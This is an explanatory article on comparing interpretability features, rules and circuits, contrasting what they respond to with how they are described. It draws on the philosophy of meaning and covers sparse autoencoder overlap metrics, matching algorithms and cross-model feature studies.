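# How to tell whether two features, rules or circuits are the same: what they respond to versus how they are described

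## What it can mean for two explanations to be the same

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by finding the internal parts that produce them and working out what each part does. A purely behavioural description covers only which outputs follow from which inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as an account of internal variables and the causal paths between them. The account must predict new examples, and researchers must be able to test it by intervening on the network.

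Researchers who have two such explanations often want to know whether both describe the same thing. For example, a team might run the same analysis twice on one language model and find something in each run that seems to respond to French text. Or two small networks might both have learned to add, and researchers might want to know whether they do it in the same way.

We can compare two features, rules or circuits by their behaviour, meaning what each responds to and what changes when someone removes it. We can also compare their descriptions, which may be English phrases or the numbers inside the network. The two methods can give different results, for reasons that philosophers of language worked out in a different setting.

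### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by weights (numbers set during training) and applies a simple non-linear function to produce a new list. Each position in a list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. The whole list of $n$ activations is an activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in $n$-dimensional space. In a language model, $n$ is usually in the thousands.

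Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the neuron may not be the best unit to explain. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, in overlapping combinations of activations. If that is right, the unit worth explaining is often a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons.

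Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock of $m$, with $m$ usually much bigger than $n$. It works in two steps:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

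In the encoder, the dot product $e_i \cdot x$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) measures how far $x$ points along the encoder direction $e_i$. The number $b_i$ acts as a threshold, and feature $i$ stays at zero unless the total is positive. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector by adding up the decoder directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector $c$. The result is only approximate, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes in its own description of the method. In the standard version, training minimises

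$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x),$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second puts a price $\lambda$ on activity, so that most features are silent on most inputs. (Other versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest feature activations.)

A feature's encoder direction determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The two can point in different ways because only the encoder direction has to distinguish the feature from others that overlap with it, so it may tilt away from the directions of those features.

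A circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out a particular task. It consists of several neurons, features or other components and the connections between them.

To compare two directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. In a space of $n$ dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is about 0.016 for $n = 4{,}096$. A score of 0.3 is far beyond chance in that space, though it would mean very little in two dimensions. The formula also assumes that both vectors are in the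 same space, so that the seventh entry of each refers to the same neuron, which is not guaranteed when the vectors come from two separately trained models.

### Two senses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word is used for single neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves the exact form open, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

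Under any of these definitions, it is also possible to confuse features inside the network with features of the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024) collects examples from two founding papers of the field in which "feature" switches between these meanings. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but in the same paper they mentioned neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. A 2022 paper on superposition by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for properties of the input, but occasionally for the mechanism that detects them.

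Williams's remedy is to borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that carries the information, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content dog heads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that the distinction separates research into what models represent from research into which internal parts represent it.

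"These two models have the same feature" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that both models represent dog heads, even if one uses a single neuron and the other uses a direction spread over hundreds. Or it may mean that an internal part of one model corresponds to an internal part of the other, in which case we need to specify how they correspond. Even within a single network, representing the same concept is not enough to make two structures the same, since a structure that researchers find for a concept may be only one of many representations of it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions. Below, "feature" always means the vehicle, a quantity that one can read off a network's activations.

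### Extension and intension

The philosophical background begins with the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people had to observe the sky to discover this because thinking about the words was not enough. Frege concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a reference. Rudolf Carnap later called these intension and extension, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces the history from Frege to Carnap.

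Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) defines the extension of a general term such as "dog" as the class of all things the term is true of. Two terms can have the same extension but different meanings, as is perhaps the case with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". The Arbital entry *Intension vs. extension* applies the distinction to AI. The extension of a network that sorts photographs into cats and non-cats is the set of photographs it classifies as cats, including any non-cats it accepts by mistake, and its intension is the network itself, including its weights. Similarly, the extension of a feature is the set of inputs on which it fires, and its intension is how that set is specified, whether by a label, a formula, a program or a set of weights.

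Two descriptions can be co-extensive, meaning that they have the same extension, for different reasons. "Divisible by 6" and "divisible by 2 and by 3" apply to the same whole numbers, and no number could fit one description but not the other. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" apply to the same animals, if they do, because of how animals happened to evolve. An animal with only one of these organs is logically possible, and a zoologist might still find one. A survey of a million numbers and a survey of a million animals could both show perfect agreement, so telling the two cases apart requires reasoning about the descriptions or looking for cases outside the survey.

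Carnap treated an intension as a function that assigns an extension to every possible state of the world. "Human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension in the actual world but different extensions in others, so their intensions differ. "Divisible by 6" and "divisible by 2 and by 3" have the same intension because they have the same extension in every possible state.

That is too coarse for anyone who cares how a computation runs. To test whether a number is divisible by 6, one program can divide it by 6 and check the remainder, while another does two divisions and combines the answers. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis proposed a finer account, in which the sense of an expression is an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this account with two definitions of "even". Under the first, a number is even if it is 0 or comes right after an odd number, and odd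 if it comes right after an even one. Under the second, which doesn't mention odd numbers, a number is even if it is 0 or comes right after a number that is not even. Both definitions yield 0, 2, 4 and so on, but by different procedures. Weights and circuits are procedures too, so we use "intension" here in the finer sense, and the two programs for divisibility by 6 have different intensions but the same extension.

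Quine doubted that the notion of sameness of meaning was sound. Attempts to define it use words such as "necessarily", which in Quine's view make sense only to someone who already understands sameness of meaning. Quine also thought that for most purposes, agreement in extension (applying to the same things) is as close to synonymy as we need to get.

### What each test compares

Researchers who want to know whether two features are the same have four basic tests, and they divide along the same line.

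| Test | What researchers compare | Side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firing overlap | The inputs on which each feature is active | Behaviour |
| Ablation effect | The change in the network's output when they remove each feature's contribution | Behaviour |
| Labels | Short descriptions in natural language, usually written by a language model | Description |
| Weights | Encoder and decoder directions, often by cosine similarity | Description |

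Firing overlap directly compares two features' extensions, the sets of inputs they fire on. Ablation tests what a feature does once it is active, which its extension leaves out. Two features could fire on the same sentences while one pushes the model towards formal wording and the other has almost no influence. Similarly, even if every animal with a heart has a kidney, as in Quine's example, removing the heart has different effects from removing the kidney.

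Researchers have no agreed theory of which of these tests is the right one. Williams and colleagues say it is an open question why an internal vector represents cats and not cat-shaped things. The reason could be the vector's relation to inputs, to the network's outputs, to the training examples or to other vectors. Someone who relies only on firing overlap is in effect assuming that the relation to inputs is what matters, while someone who relies on ablation is assuming that the relation to outputs is.

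### Why the line is not clean

The table suggests that behaviour is one thing and description another. In practice each of the tests leaks across.

Firing overlap is a limited test because nobody ever observes a whole extension. Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagines a linguist who studies the German of a speaker named Karl by noting which objects Karl will call "Hund". The linguist can determine the word's extension within some region but can only hypothesize about it beyond that region. Two linguists who agree about every object in the region can still ascribe different properties to the word, because many properties (possibly infinitely many) fit the same observations.

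Researchers compare two features on a finite set of texts or images, called probe inputs, and this set is such a region. If all the French in the probe set comes from contracts, a feature for French and a feature for French legal prose will have identical records. Carnap also allows for objects about which Karl will say neither yes nor no. Features raise a similar problem because their activations come in degrees, so researchers have to choose the level that counts as firing. An SAE of the kind described above has a natural cut-off at zero, but many ordinary neurons have no natural cut-off.

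Two descriptions can differ in meaning even if they fit the same actual cases. Suppose one linguist's dictionary translates "Pferd" as "horse" and another's translates it as "horse or unicorn". Since unicorns don't exist, both entries fit the same real animals. But a linguist can show a German speaker a picture of a unicorn and ask whether it is a Pferd, and the answer is evidence for one entry over the other. Carnap concluded that a dictionary entry is an empirical hypothesis, and that testing it means looking at possible cases as well as actual ones.

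A feature's label has the same status. "Mentions of coffee" predicts that the feature will fire on a sentence about espresso and not on one about a funeral. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a failure of this sort of prediction. Networks are easier to test than Karl because a researcher can write a strange sentence and run the network on it. So researchers can treat a label as a description and compare it with other labels, or treat it as a claim about behaviour and check what it predicts.

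Weights are the most awkward case, because comparing them looks like comparing descriptions but could in principle settle every question about behaviour as well. Carnap's paper ends with a robot whose construction plan the investigator possesses. The investigator can calculate from the plan how the robot would respond to any object, including a unicorn, without having to show it the object. Carnap judged this method more powerful than observation because it can give a general answer. A network's weights are a complete plan of this kind because, together with the rules for running the network, they determine its behaviour on every possible input.

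In practice, a description of how a feature is computed seldom determines which texts the feature responds to. An SAE feature's encoder direction, for example, describes only the last step of the computation. It specifies how the feature responds to an activation vector, but the model's earlier layers determine which vector a given text produces. Features with the same encoder direction in two different models could therefore fire on quite different texts.

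Identical weights throughout guarantee identical behaviour, but networks with different weights can also behave identically. For example, doubling $e_i$ and $b_i$ and halving $d_i$ leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged on every input, and whole networks with equal outputs can have much larger internal differences. A modern model also has billions of weights, and nobody can derive from them its response to every possible text. Researchers who want to know what the weights imply mostly run the network on more inputs, so they again depend on a probe set.

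### How much sameness a purpose needs

Williams and colleagues argue against the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. SAEs already give reason to doubt it, because the experimenter's choices determine whether an SAE yields a few broad features or many narrow ones, an effect called feature splitting. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and different aims may favour different decompositions. By the same reasoning, two features can be the same for one purpose but not for another.

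Naming is the least demanding job. To reuse the label "French text" for a feature from a second training run, someone needs that feature and the original to agree on a broad sample of ordinary text. Quine's remark about extensional agreement fits this case well. A mismatch on a rare kind of input usually makes the label only a little worse.

Carrying an edit from one model to another requires more than finding a feature that responds to the same texts. Suppose engineers find that switching off a certain feature stops a model from inventing citations, and they want the same result in its successor. A feature in the new model that fires on the same texts is a candidate, but it may play a different role in the model. The engineers need switching it off to have the same effect, without new side effects. They also need the match to hold in unusual conditions, because an edit can push activations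 to values that ordinary text rarely produces. The two features don't need to have similar labels or be computed in the same way.

The claim that two networks use the same algorithm is harder to support than either of those claims. The networks' intermediate steps have to correspond as well as their outputs, because different algorithms can agree on every possible input, as the two definitions of "even" show. Williams and colleagues point out that people often turn to mechanistic interpretability because many algorithms can solve a given task, so success at the task does not reveal which one a network uses.

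It can also be unclear what counts as the network's algorithm. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, observes that researchers who have to define "feature" tend to call it a computational primitive of the algorithm the network implements. The obvious problem, according to the post, is that there might not be a unique clean algorithm to refer to. Whether two networks share an algorithm then depends on how much detail the description includes. For example, if one program tests a number for divisibility by 2 and by 3 by dividing, and another does so by inspecting the digits, they are the same when described by what they test but different when described by how they test it.

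## Comparing features and rules by the inputs they respond to

The most direct way to compare two features is to run both on the same inputs and see how often they fire together. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the probe inputs, and decide whether to count tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads) or longer stretches such as documents.
2. Run the network, or both networks, on the inputs and record each feature's activation on every one.
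3. Set the level above which a feature counts as firing. For an SAE feature this is usually zero.
4. Compute a score for the overlap.
5. Compare the score with what two unrelated features would get by chance.

The unit chosen in step 1 can determine the result. For example, a feature that fires on the word "Eiffel" and one that fires on "Tower" often fire in the same document but never on the same token. Most of the research below counts tokens.

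### Overlap, containment and correlation

Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, feature A fires on 100, feature B fires on 80, and both fire on 60. At least one of them then fires on 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 tokens. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the shared tokens by this total:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{60}{120} = 0.5$$

Containment is the share of one feature's tokens on which the other also fires. If feature A fires on 100 tokens, feature B on 80, and both on 60, the containment of B in A is 60/80 = 0.75 and the containment of A in B is 60/100 = 0.6. This score is useful when one feature may be a narrower version of the other. Suppose a feature for French fires on 100 tokens, and a feature for French legal prose fires on just 10 of those. Their IoU is 0.1, but the containment of the narrower feature in the broader one is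 1.

Neither score takes account of how strongly the features fire. Pearson correlation does, because it uses the activations $a_t$ and $b_t$ on each token $t$, measured from their averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when one feature's activation is a fixed positive multiple of the other's, and is near 0 when the two are unrelated. If every activation in the example is either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to counts:

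$$r = \frac{10{,}000 \times 60 - 100 \times 80}{\sqrt{100 \times 9{,}900 \times 80 \times 9{,}920}} \approx 0.67$$

With real activations the figure could be higher or lower, depending on whether the two features are strongest on the same tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a variant that leaves out the averages:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]}}$$

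Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens. This also gives 0.67 in the example, because features that are inactive on most tokens have average activations close to zero.

If A and B were unrelated, they would share about 100 × 80 / 10,000 = 0.8 tokens. They share 60, which is 75 times as many. But two features that respond to different aspects of sports reports will also easily share more tokens than chance predicts, because both are active in the same documents. Overlap above chance is evidence that two features are related, but only a high score on varied inputs suggests that they are the same.

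### Pairing many features at once

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers seldom start with two candidates. They usually score every feature in one set against every feature in the other and then apply a matching rule. Take two features from each set, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each A feature with the B feature it correlates with most. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves out B2, even though B2's correlation with A1 is 0.8.

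One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner and looks for the highest total. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65, so the matching uses this pairing, even though A1 and B1 are the best single pair in the table. Thousands of features have too many possible pairings to try them all, so the standard solution is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn developed in 1955. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes using it to pair neurons, including when one layer is larger and some of its neurons stay unmatched.

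Two other rules fall in between. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) defines both, but for comparing features by direction instead of activation. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match, so here it keeps only A1–B1. Greedy matching takes the highest-scoring pair, sets those two features aside and repeats. It would also start with A1–B1, which leaves A2 paired with B2 at 0.2. A minimum score of 0.7 would reject that second pair.

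The stricter rules are more accurate but find fewer pairs. *CHORUS* (2026), a study of decoding what people see from their brain recordings, compares two matching rules on data where the correct pairs are known. In one stage of the method, Hungarian matching made 200 pairs, of which about 147 were correct. Mutual nearest neighbours, the stricter rule, kept about 134 pairs, of which about 105 were correct. It therefore made about 25 fewer wrong pairs than Hungarian matching, but also found about 42 fewer correct ones.

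SAE features may be a harder case, because many may have no counterpart and the Hungarian algorithm will pair them anyway if the two sets are the same size. Sometimes Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching give similar results. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) switched from matching nearest neighbours by direction to Hungarian matching, the two sets of matched features were almost identical, with an IoU of 0.978. Nearest-neighbour matching is suitable for checking whether a particular feature has a counterpart, while one-to-one matching is better for checking whether two SAEs have the same set of features, since it can't count one feature twice.

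### Pairing features across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used activation correlation to pair features from different language models. They ran the same web text through both models, using 30,000 tokens for the Pythia family and 22,500 for Gemma, and matched each feature in one model's SAE to the most correlated feature in the other's. The method compares activations token by token, so they chose models that split text into tokens the same way.

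Nearest-neighbour matching gives every feature a partner, even a poor one, so Lan and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs whose strongest activations fell on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose features shared no word among their five strongest tokens. They then removed cases where several features had the same partner. For one pair of middle layers in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, whose SAEs have 32,768 features each, 8,170 pairs remained before this last filter and 4,796 after it, or about 15% of the features. Typically, around 20% of pairs survived.

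When Llama 3 8B Instruct was compared with Llama 3.1 8B at layer 25, 7% of the feature pairs remained after filtering, with a mean correlation of 0.66. That mean covers only the remaining pairs, so it doesn't measure how similar the two SAEs are overall.

To check that the matches reflected what the models had learned, and not just regularities in the text, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy with randomised weights. Only about 1% of pairs survived. This figure is not comparable with the usual 20%, because they trained their own SAEs for this test on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones. Comparisons involving SAEs of this kind kept only 2 to 4% of pairs even without randomised weights, and comparing a public SAE with one of their own for the same Pythia-70m kept 4.6%. The share of matched features therefore depends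 heavily on how researchers trained the SAEs, and a low share is weak evidence that two models differ.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, is a useful test case because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with its instruction-tuned version and kept about 50% of feature pairs at layer 12. For Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, they compared layers 9, 20 and 31 and kept 22% on average, ranging from 16% to 34%. Many features thus appear to survive fine-tuning in recognisable form. The unmatched features are harder to interpret, since each version has its own SAE and separately trained SAEs differ anyway. Running a single SAE on both models can avoid this problem, because each feature then has an obvious counterpart.

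Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, took that idea further by training one set of features for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The models split text differently, so the researchers divided it into stretches with the same boundaries in all four and read the activations at the end of each stretch. A typical feature's activations in two of the models had a correlation of 0.785. This was 1.8 times the correlation for separately trained SAEs whose features were paired afterwards by best correlation, even though that method scores at least as high as any one-to-one matching could.

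Training causes some of that agreement, because it rewards the models for using the same features. When all the models choose the active features jointly, the same features necessarily fire in each model. Ognev and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation with each model choosing alone, and their features still correlated better than those of the other shared systems they tested. They then froze the features and fitted an instruction-tuned version of one of the four models to them. The median correlation with the original models was 0.786, and 31 of a typical feature's 50 strongest tokens were the same.

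### Overlap between whole sets of active features

The record of activations can be pictured as a table with a row for each feature and a column for each input. Comparing two features means comparing their rows. Comparing two columns gives the overlap between the sets of features active on two inputs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) used this overlap to test whether the active features work like a list of an input's properties.

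If features matched human concepts, words that people consider similar should activate similar sets of features. Psychologists have collected ratings of how typical things are of their category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Bolik and colleagues put each word into the same short sentence and computed the intersection over union (IoU) between the set of features active on that word and the set for the category word. In most categories, the resulting ranking barely correlated with the human one. The sets were also no better than the model's ordinary activations at sorting words into human categories.

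A second experiment added adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", with some new ones for the colour. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, 20% to 60% of the noun's features typically became inactive, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. If a noun loses 40 of its 100 features and gains 40 others, the IoU between the two sets is 60/140, or about 0.43, even though both phrases describe the same object.

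In the middle layers of a small Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Among those, around 80% had values close to the firing threshold on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Small changes in the input can evidently push a feature from just above the threshold to just below it. This affects comparisons of rows as well as columns, because two features could have identical records on bare nouns and different records on longer phrases.

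### Rules and redescriptions

The same arithmetic works for rules. A rule such as "over 65 and a non-smoker" covers the cases in a dataset that satisfy it, and two rules overlap where they cover the same cases. Redescription mining is the search for differently worded rules with nearly the same coverage. *Turning CARTwheels* (Kumar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) introduced it with examples about countries. In the paper's figures, the countries with defence budgets above $30 billion were the US, the UK, Japan, France and Germany. The permanent members of the UN Security Council are the US, the UK, Russia, France and China. Three countries are on both lists and seven are on at least one, so the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43. Replacing the budget rule with "has a declared nuclear arsenal" raises the IoU to 5/8, because the paper lists eight such countries, including all five permanent members.

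Medical data offer a more serious use. Mihelčić, Šimić and colleagues (2017), in *Using redescription mining to relate clinical and biological characteristics*, searched records from a large study of Alzheimer's disease for pairs of rules, one using questionnaires and cognitive tests and the other using blood tests and brain scans. In a group of 820 people, they found this pair:

- The clinical rule requires a score of 0 to 2 on a depression scale, an answer scored 0 to a question about whether it is wonderful to be alive, and a memory score of 0. It covers 204 people.
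- The biological rule requires eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) at between 0.5% and 16%, and a low value on a brain-scan index designed to recognise early Alzheimer's. It covers 172 people.

Both rules cover 156 people and at least one covers 220, so the IoU is 156/220 = 0.709. The containment of the biological rule in the clinical one is higher, at 0.91. Unrelated rules of these sizes would share about 204 × 172 / 820 = 43 people. To calculate how surprising the overlap is, Mihelčić and colleagues treat each person as an independent draw, with probability $p_1p_2$ of satisfying both rules:

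$$P(\text{at least 156 shared}) = \sum_{n=156}^{820} \binom{820}{n} (p_1p_2)^n (1-p_1p_2)^{820-n}$$

With $p_1 = 204/820$ and $p_2 = 172/820$, the result is below $2 \times 10^{-17}$.

The two rules share no measurements. They agree because both pick out cognitively healthy people, as in the heart and kidney example. Researchers in this field measure the two kinds of similarity separately. *A framework for redescription set construction* (2016) and *Approaches For Multi-View Redescription Mining* (2020) both use one Jaccard index for the cases two redescriptions cover and another for the attributes they mention. In a worked example from the 2016 paper, one pair has an attribute score of 3/4 and another has a score of 0/7.

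Checking all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ yes-or-no attributes shows whether two rules built from them are logically equivalent, not just whether they agree on a dataset. For example, "neither a smoker nor diabetic" and "not (a smoker or diabetic)" agree on all four combinations. Equivalence between numerical rules is easier to misjudge. "Warmer than 20 degrees" and "warmer than 22 degrees" cover the same days in any dataset that has no readings between 20 and 22, but they differ on a day at 21 degrees. *Redescription Model Mining* (2021) accordingly treats a high Jaccard index as an approximate equivalence in one dataset. Its example is a search for climate rules and animal rules that cover the same regions of the earth.

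IoU can also be high purely by chance, as Kumar and colleagues warn for two rules that each cover 90% of the cases. With 1,000 cases, two such rules that are unrelated share about 810 and leave about 10 uncovered by either, which gives an IoU of 810/990, or 0.82. The score $\rho$, which does not subtract the averages, gives 0.9, while Pearson correlation correctly gives 0. Another check is to compare the cases that each rule leaves out. Each omits 100, and about 10 of these are the same, so their IoU is only 10/190, or 0.05. The same problem arises when comparing features that fire on most tokens.

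### How the scores mislead

No score can distinguish two properties that always occur together in the probe inputs. Lan and colleagues suspect that this happens at punctuation marks, where a language model often gathers information about the preceding words. One feature might fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because of the name, and another might fire on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" because of the food. If the sample isn't varied enough to separate names from food, the comparison can match these two features with each other.

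This is why they discarded punctuation features, and a test on a small story model supports the decision. Removing features that fire on full stops and padding raised the geometric similarity score between the two feature sets from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The drawback is that some discarded features may represent real concepts that the method cannot match.

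Scores can also change with the subject of the text. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on one small story model from different random starting points and compared them on stories about animals and stories about families. All ten pairs of SAEs agreed slightly less on the family stories, with an average mismatch of 1.054 for family and 1.028 for animals on a scale from 0 to 2. In three larger models, the researchers found no clear overall difference between the topics. But particular matches can change even when the average doesn't, so a match established on one kind of text needs checking on the kind where someone intends to use it.

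Rare features produce accidental matches. Suppose a feature fires on 2 tokens out of 10,000, and another SAE has 32,768 features that each fire on 2 tokens at random. Each of those features has a chance of about 0.0004 of sharing a token with the first, so around 13 of them will. Each of those 13 has an IoU of 1/3 and a correlation of about 0.5, well above the cut-off of 0.1 that Lan and colleagues used. A best match should therefore be compared with the best match that chance would produce among all the candidates. Kumar and colleagues' first example has a similar weakness. "More than 200 Nobel prize winners" and "more than 150 billionaires" had a perfect IoU of 1, but the only country they covered was the US.

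Leaving out the weaker features is a risky remedy because much of the disagreement between SAEs may lie in them. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked features by energy, which is their average squared activation. In six combinations of model and SAE size, the weakest features, which together supplied about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40% of the mismatch. The strongest features, which supplied half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29%.

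The firing threshold affects IoU and containment. In the example with 10,000 tokens, suppose a higher threshold removes 30 of A's weakest activations, 25 of them on tokens where B is silent. A now fires on 70 tokens and shares 55 with B, so the IoU rises from 0.5 to 55/95, or 0.58, although the network has not changed. Reporting the score at several thresholds shows how much it depends on the threshold. Correlation needs no threshold, but a few very strong activations can dominate it.

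Because of feature splitting, one SAE may have a single feature where another has several. Suvorikova and colleagues work out an idealised case in which the smaller features divide up the original's inputs and copy its activations exactly. The similarity $\rho$ between the original and each piece is then the square root of that piece's share of the energy, which gives 0.71 for two equal pieces and 0.5 for four. A cut-off of 0.7 would accept the first split and reject the second, even though the pieces together reproduce the original perfectly in both cases. If the pieces fire equally often, IoU falls faster, to 0.5 and 0.25, while the containment of each piece in the original stays at 1. One-to-one matching would pair the original with a single piece and leave the others with no partner or an unrelated one.

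Real splits of one concept into several features are common enough to matter. Ognev and colleagues found two separate features for "United" in their shared set, and pointed out that counting features therefore overstates the number of concepts.

Suvorikova and colleagues let a feature divide its match among several counterparts. They treat each feature's share of its SAE's total energy as an amount to distribute, and look for the distribution that places as much as possible on similar features. In two of their SAEs for the story model, they found features whose strongest tokens both included "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, 98.75% of the first feature's amount went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's total, so nearly half of the second feature corresponds to other features.

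## Comparing features by their weights

Researchers can compare the encoder and decoder directions of two SAEs without running either, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of texts, as a comparison of firing records does. But two SAEs can have very different lists of weights and still contain the same features.

### Reordering and rescaling

Suppose an SAE has three features, for French, dates and coffee, in that order. If we swap the first and third encoder directions, along with their thresholds and decoder directions, the output stays the same on every input, because the SAE adds up the same three contributions in a different order. But an entry-by-entry comparison of the two SAEs would compare the French feature with the coffee feature. An SAE with $m$ features has $m!$ possible orderings, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse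 Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore require that a comparison give an SAE and its shuffled copy a perfect score.

Scale is arbitrary too, since multiplying a feature's encoder weights by any positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Training usually removes this freedom by keeping every decoder direction at length 1, and cosine similarity ignores length anyway. A matching rule accounts for differences in the order of the features.

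Cosines only make sense for directions in the same space, so most of the research below compares SAEs trained on the same model. These SAEs differ only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the same part of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of one SAE with those of the other, once by the cosines between encoder directions and once by the cosines between decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

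Only 42% of the features passed. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, 30% passed in SAEs with about 131,000 features.

Training more SAEs revealed more counterparts, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levels off above zero as the number of SAEs grows, which suggests that some features would stay unique to one run no matter how many runs were added.

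The share also fell when the SAEs had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on activity than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input. Earlier researchers had found that over 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs trained with the penalty.

A language model wrote labels for the features, and Paulo and Belrose scored each label by how well it predicted which texts the feature fires on. Guessing would score about 0.5. They give five pairs as examples, here with shortened labels and with the scores in brackets:

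| Alignment (cosine) | Feature in first SAE | Partner in second SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.99) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols after numbers (0.95) | Percent symbols after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in legal text (0.91) | Punctuation or short words that join clauses (0.46) |
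| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |

The three unmatched features in the middle column have good labels, so a single training run can miss features people would find meaningful. But the table exaggerates the contrast, because for pairs below 0.7 the researchers deliberately picked ones in which one feature had a good label and its partner had a bad one. Over the whole set, features that recurred in more runs tended to have better labels.

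### What a cosine of 0.7 means

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, much closer than chance would produce. Activation vectors in Pythia 160M have 768 entries, and among 32,768 random directions in that space, the closest to any given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, since only about half of one direction's squared length ($0.7^2 = 0.49$) lies along the other.

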